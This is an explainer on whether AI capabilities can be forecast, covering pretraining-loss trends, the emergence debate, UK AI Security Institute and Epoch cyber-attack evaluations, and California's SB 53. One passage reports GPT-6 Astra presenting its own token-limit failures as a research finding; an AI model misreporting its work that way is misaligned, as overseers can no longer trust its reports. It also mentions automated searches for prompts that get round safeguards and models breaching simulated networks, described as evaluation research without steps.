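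The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and only their pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

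Extending the earlier line would have given a badly wrong forecast for 2026. But that doesn't mean a scaling law failed, because a scaling law holds for a fixed training method. METR plots models by release date, and between two releases a company can buy more chips, clean up its data and change the design of the model.

Changes in training data and model design can have large effects. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They estimated that better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute over the period, and better model design a 3.7-fold increase. A scaling law fitted to the 2019 method would not have predicted either gain.

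If the method stayed the same and compute grew at a steady rate, the trend over time would slow, as METR notes. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 results imply that a company that increased its compute tenfold every year would reduce its models' loss from 1 to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, with a smaller drop each time. The 2026 acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI's compute began to grow faster, that its methods improved, or both.

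In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the break coincides with a model that the company's president described as two years of research coming together. This is plausible, and it would explain an abrupt break without any surprise about how models learn. OpenAI may even have forecast each model's loss correctly. Checking this would require the graph Raschka suggested, with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI hasn't published.

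The break might also be partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks the break is unlikely to be an artefact.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what makes current models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect this. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve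 52%*, estimates that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a given loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which loss began to fall faster in 2026 while two broad measures of capability stayed on trend. METR tentatively suggests that this is because some models make better use of long answers than others. The choice of measure had also mattered earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around then, but one of its four metrics, based on machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

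Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a middle position. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A forecast of general strength is useful, but it doesn't identify which abilities the model will have.

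OpenAI's figures illustrate the gap between predicting a model's loss and predicting its capabilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that people should expect "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. The second statement is a forecast, but it is much more precise about the loss than about the capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". That claim would be hard to prove, but OpenAI itself published the link between 0.76 and mathematics only after the results were in.

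## What the dispute means for dangerous capabilities and policy

In the CSET explainer, Woodside is concerned about abilities such as planning a biological attack or breaking into computer systems. If one of these appeared suddenly, developers and governments might have no time to put safeguards in place before somebody misused it. Failing to foresee that a model will be good at mathematics does little harm.

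A smooth metric could give warning, but Woodside doubts that anyone can easily devise one for a complex harm. His example is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours drawing up and scoring plans for biological attacks. Some groups had help from a language model, but it made no apparent difference. Woodside writes that developing an easy measurement to reveal the scale at which a future model would start to help "would not be straightforward".

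Graders can give partial credit here by scoring a mediocre plan above a hopeless one. But the result of interest is the gap between the groups with a model and the groups without, and that gap would be about zero for every model too weak to help. Each point on the graph would also take hundreds of hours of skilled work, whereas a computer can rescore a model's arithmetic answers in moments.

Testing a finished model is easier than predicting its abilities, but Woodside points out that it also leaves gaps. Good tests take time to build, and designing and running the biological trials took almost a year after GPT-4's release. People also find ways to improve a model's performance after training, such as asking it to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics. And failing to find an ability in tests doesn't prove that the model lacks it. If testers can't find a prompt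 that gets round a model's safeguards, an automated search might still find one.

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave real-world effects uncertain, because high scores don't guarantee acceptable work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

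*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Woodside's point about all-or-nothing metrics applies to this kind of office work. The two best models in that round met 65% of the grading criteria on average, which the researchers warn "is still a failed task" because a person has to find and fix every mistake.

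These results don't imply that models are less dangerous than their benchmark scores suggest. Someone attacking a computer network can try many times, needs to succeed only once, and doesn't need anyone to approve the work. Benchmarks could overstate or understate models' effects, so Woodside wants researchers to study those effects directly.

Woodside recommends significantly more research on predicting and measuring capabilities, including their real-world impact. He proposes no rule for developers, which is reasonable in a short guide to a scientific dispute but leaves policymakers without advice on what to do until the research is finished.

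### The case for expecting a warning

If abilities grow smoothly, policymakers may have less to fear. A regulator could ask developers to report partial-credit scores on dangerous tasks and act if the scores climb, without having to predict when a model will succeed.

In a 2023 article, Stanford HAI drew a conclusion of this kind from the mirage paper. It cited an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Stanford HAI suggested that the paper might resolve that concern. Schaeffer's remark that we should see artificial general intelligence coming was part of the same argument.

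Later evidence gives this view some support. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech, looked for "crashing waves", in which AI abilities surge over a small set of tasks, and "rising tides", in which they improve more continuously over many. The researchers collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found little evidence of waves and substantial evidence of tides. The results are preliminary, and performance on ordinary job tasks may be a poor guide to abilities in weapons or hacking, but the tasks are a much broader sample than the arithmetic problems in the mirage paper.

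Smooth progress gives a useful warning only if somebody is measuring the right ability, the people who can act see the results, and they act before the next model arrives. The mirage paper does not address any of these conditions.

Some in Congress were more reassured than the evidence justified. On 14 December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its plans for AI safety research. Woodside reports that the letter described the 2022 paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But the letter's footnote cites a different work, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported experiments on an early version of GPT-4.

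The committee may have meant the 2022 paper and cited the wrong one, in which case Woodside's reading matches what it intended. The claim is wrong in either case, because the mirage paper disputed only some claimed abilities and didn't analyse *Sparks*. Its argument hardly applies to *Sparks* anyway, since Bubeck and colleagues mostly tried out a single model and didn't plot scores against scale. The mistake is awkward because the committee criticised the quality of AI safety research in the same letter.

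### Woodside's hacking example, two years later

By the end of 2026, there was a good deal of evidence on how models had acquired the ability Woodside used as an example, finding and exploiting critical software vulnerabilities. Much of this evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

The AI Security Institute tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The main figures in the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* are for 80% reliability on a set of self-contained security problems. Because the problems range from short to long, the measure turns all-or-nothing results into a continuous scale.

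In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially outperformed both trends. The institute couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about five doublings, which is more than three years at the first of these rates and almost two at the second. By the following spring, Mythos Preview was solving every problem in the set that takes an expert eight hours or more. The comparison is rough, since there are only six such problems and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at the time. Still, a government that had planned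 around either rate would have expected this to take much longer.

A second kind of test can be scored with both types of metric. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, divided into 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. That is an improvement of about 40% on the partial-credit metric. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, so the score on the all-or-nothing metric rose from zero to 30%.

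Both figures are accurate, and with the step count the institute could see that models were halfway through the attack before any had finished it. The institute had also chosen this metric in advance, which is evidence against Woodside's suggestion that smooth metrics for complex tasks are hard to devise early.

The step count was less useful for predicting how often a model would finish. If all the steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, roughly as in the mirage paper's formula, an average of 16 steps would imply that Opus 4.6 finished about 22% of the time, and an average of 22 would imply 46% for Mythos Preview. The actual figures were zero and 30%. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but the shortfall is consistent with the later steps being harder.

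Mythos Preview also illustrates Woodside's warnings about testing, because an early failure didn't turn out to be a lasting limit. The version the institute first tested couldn't complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", though the institute cautioned that this didn't prove the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of the model soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and The Last Ones in six.

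Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to judge how unusual Mythos Preview was. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A defender relying on the trend would have had roughly seven months less than expected to prepare for Mythos Preview.

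The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they have been told about. Epoch found weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to look for them, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Woodside's example treats finding and exploiting flaws as a single ability, but finding them seems to have improved more gradually than exploiting them.

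In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

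Other tests make the same advance look less abrupt. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of the company's sets of challenges. CyScenarioBench simulates complete attacks, and FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real products. The Atomic suite has 22 narrower challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. The table compares the two models on CyScenarioBench, FrontierCyber and Zero Energy.

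| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the first row would think the ability had appeared suddenly, while the last row alone would suggest no change. Zero Energy is a single network, so the score jumps to the maximum once a model can reliably beat it. Averaging over many challenges of different difficulty makes scores change more gradually, even when each challenge is pass or fail. The mirage paper's point about choosing metrics therefore also applies to choosing tests.

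The December result is a limited guide to real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the result is close to what Woodside imagined. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating, and the institute agreed that the evidence supported the rating for both models.

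These results don't cleanly test whether abilities emerge with scale, because the institute and Epoch plot models by date rather than training compute, and developers changed their training methods over the same period, most obviously when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Results also depend on how many tokens a model may use during a test. When the institute measures time horizons, it allows 2.5 million tokens per problem, because without a cap the best models succeed too often to measure. It allowed up to 100 million on the simulated networks and thinks more would have helped. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer could unintentionally produce a model that is better at hacking, even without making it larger.

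The results don't settle the argument between Wei and Schaeffer. For policy, though, when an ability arrives matters more than how much compute it took. Hacking ability had been improving visibly for years, so its arrival was not a surprise, but the people measuring it most closely were wrong about the timing by months.

Defenders got some time to prepare for Mythos Preview because Anthropic was cautious after training it, not because of a forecast. Anthropic tested the model before release, judged it too dangerous for general use, and first gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. This depended on Anthropic's choice to hold the model back. A competitor could have chosen differently, and GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. Sceptics quoted by Epoch pointed out that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe,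 which again shows that test scores do not measure harm.

### Woodside and California's SB 53

After working at CSET, Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it; this bill's author was Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025). The Intelligence Horizon's podcast episode about the law, *Thomas Woodside (Secure AI Project)*, introduces Woodside as one of the law's lead advocates.

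Woodside publicly defended the bill on grounds of transparency. In a press release from Encode, another of the sponsors, he cited a growing consensus that the largest developers should be open about their safety practices, and said that SB 53 "ensures exactly that". He had made a similar argument in February 2024, when he called for Congress to require reporting.

The law relies on prediction mostly through its threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written less than three weeks before the signing, explains that a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train past that threshold, so the law can apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

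The threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with that much compute are the most likely to be dangerous. This seems a reasonable way to decide who should test their models, and it requires no forecast of any particular ability. But the threshold will miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous through better methods, and it doesn't count the tokens a model uses after training. The law partly allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions.

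Most of the other duties depend on testing and disclosure. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they test for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and what they do in response. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. When these developers release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

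These assessments examine existing models, so they don't depend on forecasting, but they still have the weaknesses of testing. A developer has to report again when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the framework only has to describe how the developer decides what counts as substantial. A new prompting technique, or a user choosing to use forty times as many tokens, doesn't modify the model and so doesn't trigger this requirement.

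The word "foreseeable" may also matter, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer whose model did something unexpected could argue that the risk fell outside this definition. That argument would be hard to make about hacking after the 2026 tests, but easier to make about an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Legislators narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause harm. A break-in that injures nobody might therefore not qualify, even though such near misses could be regulators' earliest sign of a new ability.
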